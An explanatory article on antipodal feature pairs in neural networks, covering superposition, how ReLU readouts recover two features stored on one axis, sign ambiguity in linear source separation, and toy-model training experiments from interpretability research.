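# Antipodal feature pairs and the sign ambiguity in linear source separation

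## Features, directions and the antipodal pair

An antipodal pair is two features that a neural network stores as opposite directions along one axis of its activation space. Suppose a model's internal state records whether a text mentions a cat and whether it mentions a car. Mentioning a cat adds some vector u to the state, and mentioning a car adds −u. The model then stores both facts in one dimension instead of two, as a number that is positive for a cat and negative for a car.

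Such pairs matter in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of that work starts by splitting the internal state into features. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two long-established ways of finding directions in data, return a single line for the two features in an antipodal pair.

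### Activations as sums of directions

A network layer turns each input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is the activation vector h. If the layer has m neurons, h has m dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", with a value f that is zero when the property is absent and positive when it is present. Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They found "feature" hard to define and, after considering three definitions, settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. They also wanted to exclude arbitrary combinations. On their account, cat and car are features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of features, although cat − car is exactly what an antipodal pair stores.

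Each feature has a direction, the vector that it adds to the activations per unit of its value. With d features the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf,

where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions and f lists the values. Only this last step is linear. Working out whether an image contains a dog may take many nonlinear layers.

The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that trained networks have this form. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it as an approximation that holds for inputs drawn from the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a remainder term for noise and structure not captured by the features. In small synthetic models the formula holds exactly, because the experimenter builds it in.

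Take three features in a layer with two neurons, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. An input on which the first feature has value 2, the second is absent and the third has value 1 gives

h = 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

### Interference, superposition and the ReLU

Anyone who knows the three directions can try to read the values back by taking the dot product of h with each of them. The results are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, and the true values are 2, 0 and 1. The excess is interference, the part of one feature's readout that comes from other active features:

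wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first term on the right is the signal and the sum is the interference. The third readout is too high by 1.2 because w₁ · w₃ = 0.6 and the first feature has value 2. The second feature is absent, yet its readout is 0.8.

No choice of directions can remove the problem, since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues give the general bound. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared dot products summed over all ordered pairs come to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, reached when they are 120° apart. The directions in the example give 2.

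Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read. Elhage and colleagues used the term for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto and colleagues give a sharper definition with two conditions. Each feature in the set must have a direction with a nonzero dot product with at least one other direction in the set. And a single decoder, meaning any function from h to estimated values, must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance ε, so that

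1 − (mean squared error for fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ) ≥ 1 − ε.

A score of 1 is perfect recovery, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

The first condition concerns directions, not neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features on perpendicular directions, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features still don't interfere. A neuron with mixed responses is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Conversely, an antipodal pair may be present even if no single neuron stands out as carrying it, because the pair's axis can lie at any angle to the neurons.

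Recovery looks hopeless if the only tool is the dot product, given what happened to the readouts above. A nonlinear step changes the situation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Elhage and colleagues put one at the output of a toy autoencoder, a small network that compresses a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the list:

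f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Here W compresses the d feature values into the m numbers of h. The transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature direction, the bias b adds a learned constant for each feature, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between f and f̂, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the same matrix is used for compression and readout, it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. Other versions drop this restriction. For example, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) train a separate readout matrix in *Hidden, Not Deleted*.

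The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ, which determine the interference between features. The ReLU makes the sign of this interference matter. When a feature is absent, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, but positive interference produces a false reading. When a feature is present, interference of either sign distorts its reading. A negative bias can also push small positive interference below zero, but it shrinks the readings of features that are present as well.

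Turning w₃ to (−1, 0) in the three-feature example, while keeping w₁ and w₂ fixed, leaves the summed squared overlap at 2, so by that measure the arrangement is no better than before. But all of the overlap is now between the first and third features, where it is negative, and the second feature has a dimension to itself.

### Two features on one axis

Two features form an antipodal pair when their directions are u and −u for some unit vector u. Their shared axis is the line through the origin along u. Elhage and colleagues introduced the word "antipodal" for the smallest case, two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1].

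If every other feature has a direction perpendicular to u, then the activation along u is

s = u · h = f₁ − f₂,

and s is all that the layer retains about the two features. Elhage and colleagues also define a feature's dimensionality, roughly the share of a dimension that it gets. For each member of an antipodal pair this comes to 1/(1 + 1), or one half, the same figure that Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gives in a later reproduction. Exact opposition is too strict a test for networks that learn their own directions, so an experimenter has to choose a cut-off. Samanta and colleagues count a learned pair as antipodal when the cosine of the angle between the two directions is below −0.9.

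With two features there are four on/off patterns. Let m₁ and m₂ be the values that the features take when they are on.

| First feature | Second feature | s in general | s when both magnitudes are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | m₁ | 1 |
| off | on | −m₂ | −1 |
| on | on | m₁ − m₂ | 0 |

When the magnitudes are equal, the two contributions to h cancel, so "both on" and "both off" produce the same activation and no decoder can distinguish them from h.

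Unequal magnitudes avoid that collision but create others. In an example from Samanta and colleagues, an input with first feature 0.6 and second feature 0.3 has activation 0.3 along the axis, the same as an input with only the first feature on, at 0.3. More generally, adding the same amount to both values leaves s unchanged. No decoder can give the right values for both inputs, because the information that distinguishes them is lost when they are stored as the same vector.

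Two features on perpendicular directions do not have this problem. They occupy two dimensions, so a dot product returns each value correctly for every pattern, including "both on". A signed variable occupies one dimension, as the antipodal pair does, but it is a single quantity that can be positive or negative, so "both on" has no meaning for it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) gives the example of an axis from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high", which one signed number can describe as well as two nonnegative ones do. It is harder to tell from activations alone which description is right.

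### The running example

The running example is one antipodal pair in which each feature is on with probability p = 0.1 and has magnitude 1 when on. Shi and colleagues analyse the same pair for general p. Samanta and colleagues also use a probability of 0.1, in a larger model with sixteen features in four dimensions and magnitudes spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.

The example has two versions because p does not determine how often the two features are on together. In the independent version, whether one feature is on does not change the probability that the other is on. In the mutually exclusive version, the two are never on for the same input.

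| Pattern | s | Probability, independent | Probability, mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| first only | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| second only | −1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| both on | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the independent version, s is zero on 82% of inputs, and in about one in 82 of those cases both features are active and cancel out. In the exclusive version, s determines both values on every input, so the features can share an axis without losing information. Elhage and colleagues generate exclusive data by setting a whole set of features to zero with some probability and otherwise activating one of them at random. With two features and a probability of 0.8, their procedure gives the on/off frequencies in the last column, though they draw the magnitudes uniformly between 0 and 1.

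Elhage and colleagues use "anticorrelated" for features that never occur together, while Wieciech and colleagues use it for pairs that lie in opposite directions. The first property concerns the values f and the second concerns the matrix W, and either can hold without the other. In the independent version, the directions are exactly opposite but the correlation between the values is zero. Even in the exclusive version, the correlation is only −1/9, because both features are off on most inputs.

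The two versions are also hard to tell apart from the activations. If the features are exclusive and each is on with probability 0.09, then s is 0 on 82% of inputs, +1 on 9% and −1 on 9%. Independent features with p = 0.1 give the same distribution. Someone who sees only s and does not know p therefore cannot tell whether the two features ever occur together.

All of these calculations take the directions as known. Source separation is the problem of finding both the directions and the values from samples of h alone. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices.

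Linear source separation has no unique answer without assumptions about the sources. In *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*, Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026) set up the problem with the order and signs of the sources left open even under such assumptions. They also assume that no source's direction is a linear combination of the others. An antipodal pair violates that assumption however many neurons the layer has, because −u is a multiple of u. The open sign matters little when each source has its own axis, because flipping a source only reverses its scale. When two features share an axis, only the sign distinguishes their directions.

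## How a ReLU reads two features from one number

Two ReLUs are enough to use that sign. One returns ReLU(s) as the estimate of the first feature, and the other returns ReLU(−s) as the estimate of the second. The toy autoencoder ReLU(WᵀWf + b) does this when W = [1, −1] and both biases are zero. For the independent version of the running example, with p = 0.1, the estimates are as follows.

| Pattern | Probability | s | ReLU readout | Best linear readout |
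|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0.81 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| first only | 0.09 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.4) |
| second only | 0.09 | −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| both on | 0.01 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |

When only the first feature is present, s is 1. The first ReLU returns 1, and the second receives −1 and returns 0, so both outputs are correct. When only the second feature is present, s is −1 and the outputs are swapped. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are present, because s is then 0 and both outputs are 0 instead of 1.

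### The two readouts compared

Both features are on with probability p², and each then has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error for each feature is p². A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The recovery score from the definition of superposition, usually called R², is therefore

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.01/0.09, or 0.889.

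Shi and colleagues compare this with the best linear readout, meaning the best estimate of the form a + cs. For the first feature, the best slope c is the covariance of f₁ and s divided by the variance of s. Because the features are independent, the covariance is just the variance of f₁, p(1 − p). The variance of s is twice that, because both features contribute to it. So c = 1/2, the best estimate is p + s/2, and

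R² = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

at every p.

The reason for the gap is easiest to see by splitting f₁ into two halves:

f₁ = ½(f₁ − f₂) + ½(f₁ + f₂).

The layer stores the first half, s/2, but not the sum of the features, which the second half depends on. For independent features of equal variance, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so a linear readout can only replace the sum with a constant. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, though, and here the sum must be 1 whenever s is 1 or −1. The sum equals |s| unless both features are on, and replacing the sum with |s| gives ½(s + |s|), which is ReLU(s).

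This also explains why sparsity helps the ReLU readout but not the linear one. At p = 0.1, the linear readout has a mean squared error of 0.045 per feature, and about two thirds of that comes from inputs with exactly one feature on. Lowering p makes those inputs rarer, but it also reduces each feature's variance, and the ratio of error to variance stays at one half. The ReLU readout errs only when both features are on. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance falls by a factor of about nine and the ReLU readout's error by a factor of 100, which raises its R² to 0.990. The ReLU readout loses its advantage when features are common. Both readouts have an R² of 0.5 at p = 1/3, and the ReLU readout's R² is 0 at p = 1/2.

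When the two features are mutually exclusive, the ReLU readout makes no errors. The linear readout improves only to 1/(2(1 − p)), or 0.556 at p = 0.1.

Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to within the chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. With a tolerance of 0.2, both features of the running example are in non-linear superposition.

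A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to predict a feature from activations. A probe fitted to predict the value of f₁ would leave half the variance unexplained, even though a ReLU can read the feature almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore caution against taking a low linear-probe score as a sign that the feature is absent. PCA and ICA components are also linear functions of h, so at best they recover s without splitting it by sign.

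### Sharing the axis or dropping a feature

A network with one dimension could also store only the first feature and always return 0 for the second. The first feature then has no error, and the second has a mean squared error of p. The antipodal pair has errors on both features, for a total of 2p². This total is lower than p whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, for example, the total error is 0.02 for the pair and 0.1 for the single feature.

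This comparison is a little unfair to the single feature. Returning 0 isn't the best choice for a feature about which the decoder has no information, and Shi and colleagues note that returning the mean does better. The error on the dropped feature is then its variance, p(1 − p), and the pair wins only if

2p² < p(1 − p), that is, if p < 1/3.

The ReLU and linear readouts also tie at p = 1/3, because a linear readout of the pair has the same total error as storing one feature and returning the mean for the other. That error is 2 · ½p(1 − p) = p(1 − p), so sharing the axis gains nothing with a linear decoder.

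The pair's readout can improve as well, though. When s = 0, the probability that both features are on is

q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The readout ReLU((1 − q)s + q) returns q when s = 0, and for p below 1/2 it still returns 1 when s = 1 and 0 when s = −1. These are the average values of f₁ given s, so no decoder has a lower mean squared error. With this adjustment, the pair is again better at every p below 1/2. At p = 0.1, q is about 0.012 and the adjustment raises R² only from 0.889 to 0.890. For sparse features of equal magnitude, two plain ReLUs are therefore close to the best possible decoder.

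All of these thresholds assume that the two features are equally common and equally important. They come from comparing arrangements specified in advance, and don't measure how often training arrives at the better one.

### Inputs that no decoder can tell apart

Once magnitudes vary, the missing sum becomes a missing number. For nonnegative features, the pairs of values that produce a given s are

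(ReLU(s) + t, ReLU(−s) + t), for any t ≥ 0.

The ReLU readout always returns the pair with t = 0, so it gives (0.3, 0) for both colliding inputs from Samanta and colleagues, (0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.3). The error on each feature equals the smaller of the two true values, so it is unbounded if both features can be arbitrarily large at once.

A cleverer decoder could only use how common the different inputs are. Suppose the two features have the probabilities and magnitudes used by Samanta and colleagues and nothing else interferes. An activation of 0.3 along the axis then comes from the first feature alone about 94% of the time and from both features together about 6% of the time, so returning (0.3, 0) is usually but not always correct.

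The same tradeoff appears when Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is on with value v, the three dot products are v, −v/2 and −v/2, and the ReLUs set the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features have the same value, their contributions add up to the zero vector, which is also the result when no feature is on.

### Suppressing and restoring one output

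The calculations above assume a working readout. Samanta and colleagues trained one, silenced its output for one member of a pair, and then tried to restore it. In their sixteen-feature model, they gave features A and B exactly opposite directions and froze the encoder, which kept every feature's contribution to h fixed.

They first trained the readout to reconstruct all sixteen features. Then they trained it further with a penalty on the size of B's output, weighted sixteen times as heavily as B's reconstruction error. The other fifteen outputs kept their usual objective. They did this for 100 models with different random seeds. B's output ended up near zero on most inputs, whether or not B was present.

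They then tried two repairs. The first restored the bias that B's output had after the original training and left the suppressed weights in place. The second replaced the ReLU on that output with an absolute value, so that a strongly negative score gives a large positive output instead of zero.

The test used 4,096 new inputs in which A, B and the other features could occur together. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without B, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. A high AUROC is easier to reach than a high R² because AUROC doesn't depend on scale. In the running example, s itself has an AUROC of 0.955 for the presence of the first feature.

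The suppressed output had a mean AUROC of 0.505. Restoring the bias raised it to 0.815. Taking the absolute value lowered it to 0.159, far worse than chance.

When B is present alone with magnitude m, the score entering B's ReLU is z = qm + b, where b is the bias and q (no longer a probability) is the amount by which one unit of B raises the score. When A is present alone with the same magnitude, z = −qm + b. The gain q was positive in all 100 models, so B still raised its own score after suppression. The example below shows what each repair does, using made-up values of 0.3 for qm, −1 for the suppressed bias and 0 for the restored bias.

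| Input | z after suppression | ReLU | Absolute value | ReLU with restored bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| neither | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A only | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Suppression keeps the three scores in the right order but moves them all below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero for each. Restoring the bias raises all three scores by the same amount and preserves their order. Taking the absolute value instead reverses the order, so the input that contains only A gets the largest "B" reading. When Samanta and colleagues compared B-only inputs with A-only inputs, the absolute-value output had an AUROC of exactly 0 in all 100 models.

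A's presence only partly explains the 0.159. Nine in ten inputs without B have no A either, and even on an empty input the absolute-value output averaged 0.766. In a test without A, the AUROC of the absolute-value output was 0.135. The wider sweep of the same experiment includes models in which A and B start in perpendicular directions, and the results were almost the same: 0.811 with the bias restored and 0.151 with the absolute value. The experiment therefore supports a claim about signed scores in general. The direction in which B moves the score identifies it, so an operation that discards the sign loses that information. The antipodal pair adds a second feature that moves the score the opposite way, so losing the sign also turns A into false evidence for B. If the scores were centred on zero instead, the absolute value would give A and B equal outputs at equal magnitudes.

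Restoring the bias only partly recovered B. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Most of the shortfall in ranking was present before the suppression. In a separate set of 30 antipodal models, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored. The other fourteen features interfere with B in a space of only four dimensions. On inputs containing only A or B, the restored output in the main experiment reached an AUROC of 0.946.

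Another 30 models used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that lets small negative values through. Suppression reduced B's typical output in these models from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. This suggests that the flat part of the ReLU hides B in the main experiment. The frozen encoder matters just as much, because it preserves B's contribution to h. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same rate as the readout during suppression, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501.

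Editing the stored state is less selective than adjusting the readout, because any linear map that sends u to zero also sends −u to zero. When Samanta and colleagues removed the shared direction from 30 antipodal models, B's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.499 and the mean squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.046.

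## When training places two features in opposite directions

The opposite directions are an assumption in the running example, and Samanta and colleagues imposed them in the suppression experiment. Training can also produce opposite directions. The training objective has no term for the angle between two directions, so the explanation has to come from the squared error.

### The error from one active feature

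Elhage and colleagues sort the toy autoencoder's expected loss by how many features are on. For n features, each on independently with probability p,

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + …,

where L_k adds up the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalizes positive biases, which cause false readings on an empty input. When features are sparse, most of the remaining loss comes from L₁. If the active feature has value 1 and feature i has importance Iᵢ,

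L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the error in reconstructing the active feature. The second is the interference when feature i is on and feature j is off, so the readout for j should be zero. With zero biases, the ReLU removes negative interference on these inputs, so only positive interference adds its square to the loss.

Without the ReLU, the interference term is (wᵢ · wⱼ)², so positive and negative dot products of the same size add equally to the loss. The table gives L₁ for two equally important features in one dimension, with zero biases.

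| W | Own error | Interference, linear | Interference, ReLU | Total, linear | Total, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 1] | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| [0.71, −0.71] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

For W = [a, b], the linear loss is 1 + (a² + b² − 1)², which is never below 1, so storing the second feature doesn't help a linear model. If the importances differ, a W of length 1 has a linear loss of I₁b² + I₂a², which is lowest when W keeps the more important feature and drops the other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained linear models. With m dimensions, the models always kept the m most important features, much as PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance.

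Correlation between features changes which direction a linear model keeps. When two features are equally common and never occur together, the direction of greatest variance is their difference. A linear model can therefore also learn to place them in opposite directions, but it still can't recover the two features separately.

The ReLU also explains why features come in pairs rather than in larger groups on one axis. If three features lie on one line, at least two point the same way and interfere positively. In m dimensions, there can be at most 2m directions without any two having a positive dot product, and reaching 2m requires an antipodal pair on each of m perpendicular axes.

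### How often the two features can coincide

L₁ leaves out the inputs on which an antipodal pair fails. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, both are on together with probability c, and each has magnitude 1 when on. With zero biases, three arrangements in one dimension compare as follows.

| W | Error when exactly one is on | Error when both are on | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 0 or 1 | 1 | p |
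| [1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 2c |
| [0.71, 0.71] | 0.5 | 0 | p − c |

The antipodal pair is better than dropping a feature when c < p/2, meaning that when one feature is on, the other is on less than half the time. Mutually exclusive features always meet this condition because c = 0. Independent features have c = p², so they meet it when p < 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier comparison of readouts.

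Two features can be clearly positively correlated and still have a lower error as an antipodal pair than with one of them dropped, provided they are rarely active together. If each feature is active with probability p and both are active with probability c, their correlation is (c − p²)/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.1, the correlation ranges from a minimum of −0.11, when the features are never active together, to +0.44 at the threshold c = 0.05.

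The third row of the table shows another alternative, in which both features point the same way and each output returns their average. This does better than dropping a feature if the two are ever active at the same time, and better than the antipodal pair if c is above p/3. At p = 0.1, that threshold is a correlation of 0.26. Independent features reach it at p = 1/3.

Trained models can end up in this third arrangement. In a comment published with the 2022 paper and cited by Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. He found a "confused feature" regime, in which both weights are near 0.71 even though the inputs are uncorrelated. It appears when both features are common and important. The table suggests that this happens because common features often occur together even when they are independent.

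The thresholds also depend on the magnitudes. With the uniform magnitudes that Elhage and colleagues use, the pair's squared error on each feature averages 1/6 when both are on. A dropped feature has an average squared error of 1/3 when it is on. The pair's total error is therefore c/3, which is lower than the p/3 from dropping a feature unless the features always occur together. The same-direction arrangement has an error of p/3 − c/4, so the pair has a lower error if c is below 4p/7. Varied magnitudes therefore favor sharing an axis more than the running example implies.

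### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tested the smallest case by training models with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature is on from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They recorded whether the second feature was missing, shared the axis with the first, or had the dimension to itself. They also calculated the loss for the weights that represent these outcomes, which are [1, 0], [1, −1] and [0, 1] respectively. Both the trained models and the calculation showed sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

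The unit-magnitude calculation gives a version of that diagram. If the second feature has importance r and the features are independent, the pair's error is (1 + r)p², while dropping the less important feature gives an error of p or rp, whichever is smaller. At p = 0.4, the pair has the lower error only if r is between 2/3 and 3/2. At p = 0.1 the range is 1/9 to 9, and at p = 0.01 it includes every value of r that Elhage and colleagues tried. Sparse features can therefore share an axis even when one is far more important than the other.

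The boundaries are sharp because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though each arrangement's loss changes smoothly. With r slightly below 1, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 at the crossing. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, by analogy with physics.

With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, their models went through three stages:

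- When features were dense, the model gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not store the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs. The model still did not store the fifth.
- At 90% sparsity, all five features formed a pentagon.

A plane can hold at most four directions without positive interference, and two antipodal pairs use all four. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature causes false readings in both of its neighbours. For equally important features with magnitude 1 and zero biases, the two arrangements can be compared by their total error.

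| Inputs | Two pairs, fifth feature dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| the 5 with one feature on | 1 | 0.95 |
| the 10 with two features on | 8 | 9.4 |

The pairs do better than the pentagon when two features are active, but slightly worse when only one is. Greater sparsity gives more weight to inputs with one active feature, which is consistent with the order in which the arrangements appeared. Biases increase the pentagon's advantage on these inputs. If the active value is always 1, a bias of −0.45 removes the pentagon's error completely, with the squared lengths raised to 1.45 to compensate. If the value varies, some error remains because the same bias sets small values to zero.

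A feature's frequency matters as well as its importance. In another experiment with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and each active on 5% of inputs, and the best solution arranged them in a pentagon. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two antipodal pairs and left out the rare feature.

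Gradient descent did not move easily from one geometry to another, and it often ended at a suboptimal solution. A single training run may therefore not reach the arrangement that is best according to the calculations, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each of these models several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### Half a dimension per feature

To find such arrangements in larger models, Elhage and colleagues use feature dimensionality. Its exact formula for feature i is

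Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, against 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. Shi and colleagues note that the values of D cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, which is why it makes sense to read D as a share.

In their main test, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they increased sparsity, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels instead of falling steadily. When they inspected the features in that range, they found antipodal pairs, so such pairs are not limited to models with two or five features. The two features in a pair can also point in almost exactly opposite directions. In a toy model that Bal trained, two learned pairs had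 cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999.

A feature can have D = 1/2 without belonging to an antipodal pair. The formula squares the dot products, which removes their sign, so two features pointing in the same direction also have D = 1/2. A feature at 45° to each of two others gets the same value, since 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. Identifying an antipodal pair therefore requires checking the dot products themselves.

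The same measure shows how the pairs form during training. In a model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw the dimensionality of individual features make sudden jumps that coincided with sharp drops in the loss. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models hide many such jumps, but think there is a good chance that the detailed geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

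### Which features become partners

The threshold on c determines whether a pair is worth having. When a feature has several possible partners, the best is the one it coincides with least often, because that makes the penalty of 2c smallest.

Elhage and colleagues studied this with two pairs of features in two dimensions. The models placed the features of a pair in opposite directions when they were never on together, and at right angles when they were always on or off together.

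The losses from pairing and dropping features explain both results. Let each set be active independently with probability a. In the exclusive version, a feature is active together with its set partner with probability 0 and with a given feature from the other set with probability a²/4. In the correlated version, these probabilities are a and a². Pairing exclusive features either way gives a lower loss than dropping one, so rarity is enough for pairs to form, and exclusivity determines which features are paired. In the correlated version, two opposite pairs can separate set partners only by pairing features across sets. Elhage and colleagues observed such cross-set pairs with two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, though training sometimes produced a different arrangement.

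Samanta and colleagues measured how often a particular pair forms. They trained the encoder and readout together from scratch for 8,000 steps in each of 1,200 runs. The runs covered six sparsity levels from 50% to 99%, hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and ten random seeds for each combination. They also varied g, the probability that a "gate" removed one of two chosen features, A and B, at random when both were on.

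Samanta and colleagues then applied their cosine cut-off of −0.9 to the directions of A and B.

| Gate probability g | All runs | Runs with a levelled-off loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 240 (5.4%) | 13 of 191 (6.8%) |
| 0.25 | 61 of 240 (25.4%) | 60 of 203 (29.6%) |
| 0.5 | 76 of 240 (31.7%) | 72 of 205 (35.1%) |
| 0.75 | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | 83 of 205 (40.5%) |
| 1 | 116 of 240 (48.3%) | 113 of 201 (56.2%) |

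The 5.4% in the first row counts only runs where A and B ended up opposite each other, so antipodal pairs may still be common without a gate. If the sweep used the sixteen features of the paper's base model, and A always ended up opposite some other feature chosen at random, that feature would be B in one run out of 15, or 6.7%. The table therefore mostly shows how the gate affects which feature ends up opposite A.

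The largest increase comes from the smallest gate, g = 0.25, which removes only a quarter of the coincidences. This is expected if A's possible partners are otherwise equivalent, since even a weak gate then makes B the partner that adds the least loss. Even at full gate, where A and B never coincide, they formed a pair in fewer than half of the runs. A quarter of the sweep used sixteen hidden dimensions, enough to give each of the sixteen features its own, so pairing offered little benefit in those runs. Other runs without the pair may have ended in a worse arrangement, as the models of Elhage and colleagues often did.

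The gate also changes how often A and B occur. If each is on with probability p before gating, that probability becomes p − gp²/2 afterwards, while the probability that both are on falls from p² to (1 − g)p². At full gate, a frequency of 0.1 becomes 0.095 and a frequency of 0.5 becomes 0.375. The larger drop could matter by itself, because rarer features received less room in the 2022 experiments. The sweep therefore does not isolate the effect of exclusivity, although the change in frequency is slight at the sparser settings. Samanta and colleagues note this and add that they have records of each run but no saved models, so nobody can re-examine the learned weights.

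### When interference helps

So far interference has been either harmless or harmful. For features that often occur together it can also be useful. When both features are on with value 1, the readout of the first is

ReLU(‖w₁‖² + w₁ · w₂ + b₁).

If two features have the same direction vector, with squared length 0.5, each contributes half of the other's reading, for a total of 1. In an antipodal pair, the second feature cancels the first.

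Elhage and colleagues observed the switch between the two strategies with six features in two dimensions, grouped into three pairs whose members were always on together. When features were on at most 5% of the time, all six had separate directions, arranged in a hexagon with correlated features side by side. As the features became more common, each pair in turn collapsed into a single direction, (f₁ + f₂)/√2. A collapsed pair stores the sum of its two features and loses their difference, which is the opposite of what an antipodal pair does.

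Prieto and colleagues argue that reinforcing interference matters more than the early toy models suggest, because features of real data are correlated in richer ways. They first trained autoencoders on twelve synthetic features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular arrangement as a linear model. It learned antipodal pairs with six to ten dimensions, and perpendicular directions with twelve. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve features fit into antipodal pairs without positive interference. Correlation alone thus did not prevent the pairs from forming, but they disappeared when there were too few dimensions to hold them.

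For a more realistic test, they trained autoencoders on Wikipedia passages, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. The month names formed a circle, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The model hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only active word, but other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained it. This contradicts the assumption behind L₁ that a feature is easiest to read when no others are active.

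Prieto and colleagues found both mechanisms in the same 800-dimensional model. With an R² cut-off of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Pentagons and looser arrangements also need a nonlinear decoder, so 4,073 is not a count of antipodal pairs, but it does show that filtering by the ReLU remains important with the word statistics of real text.

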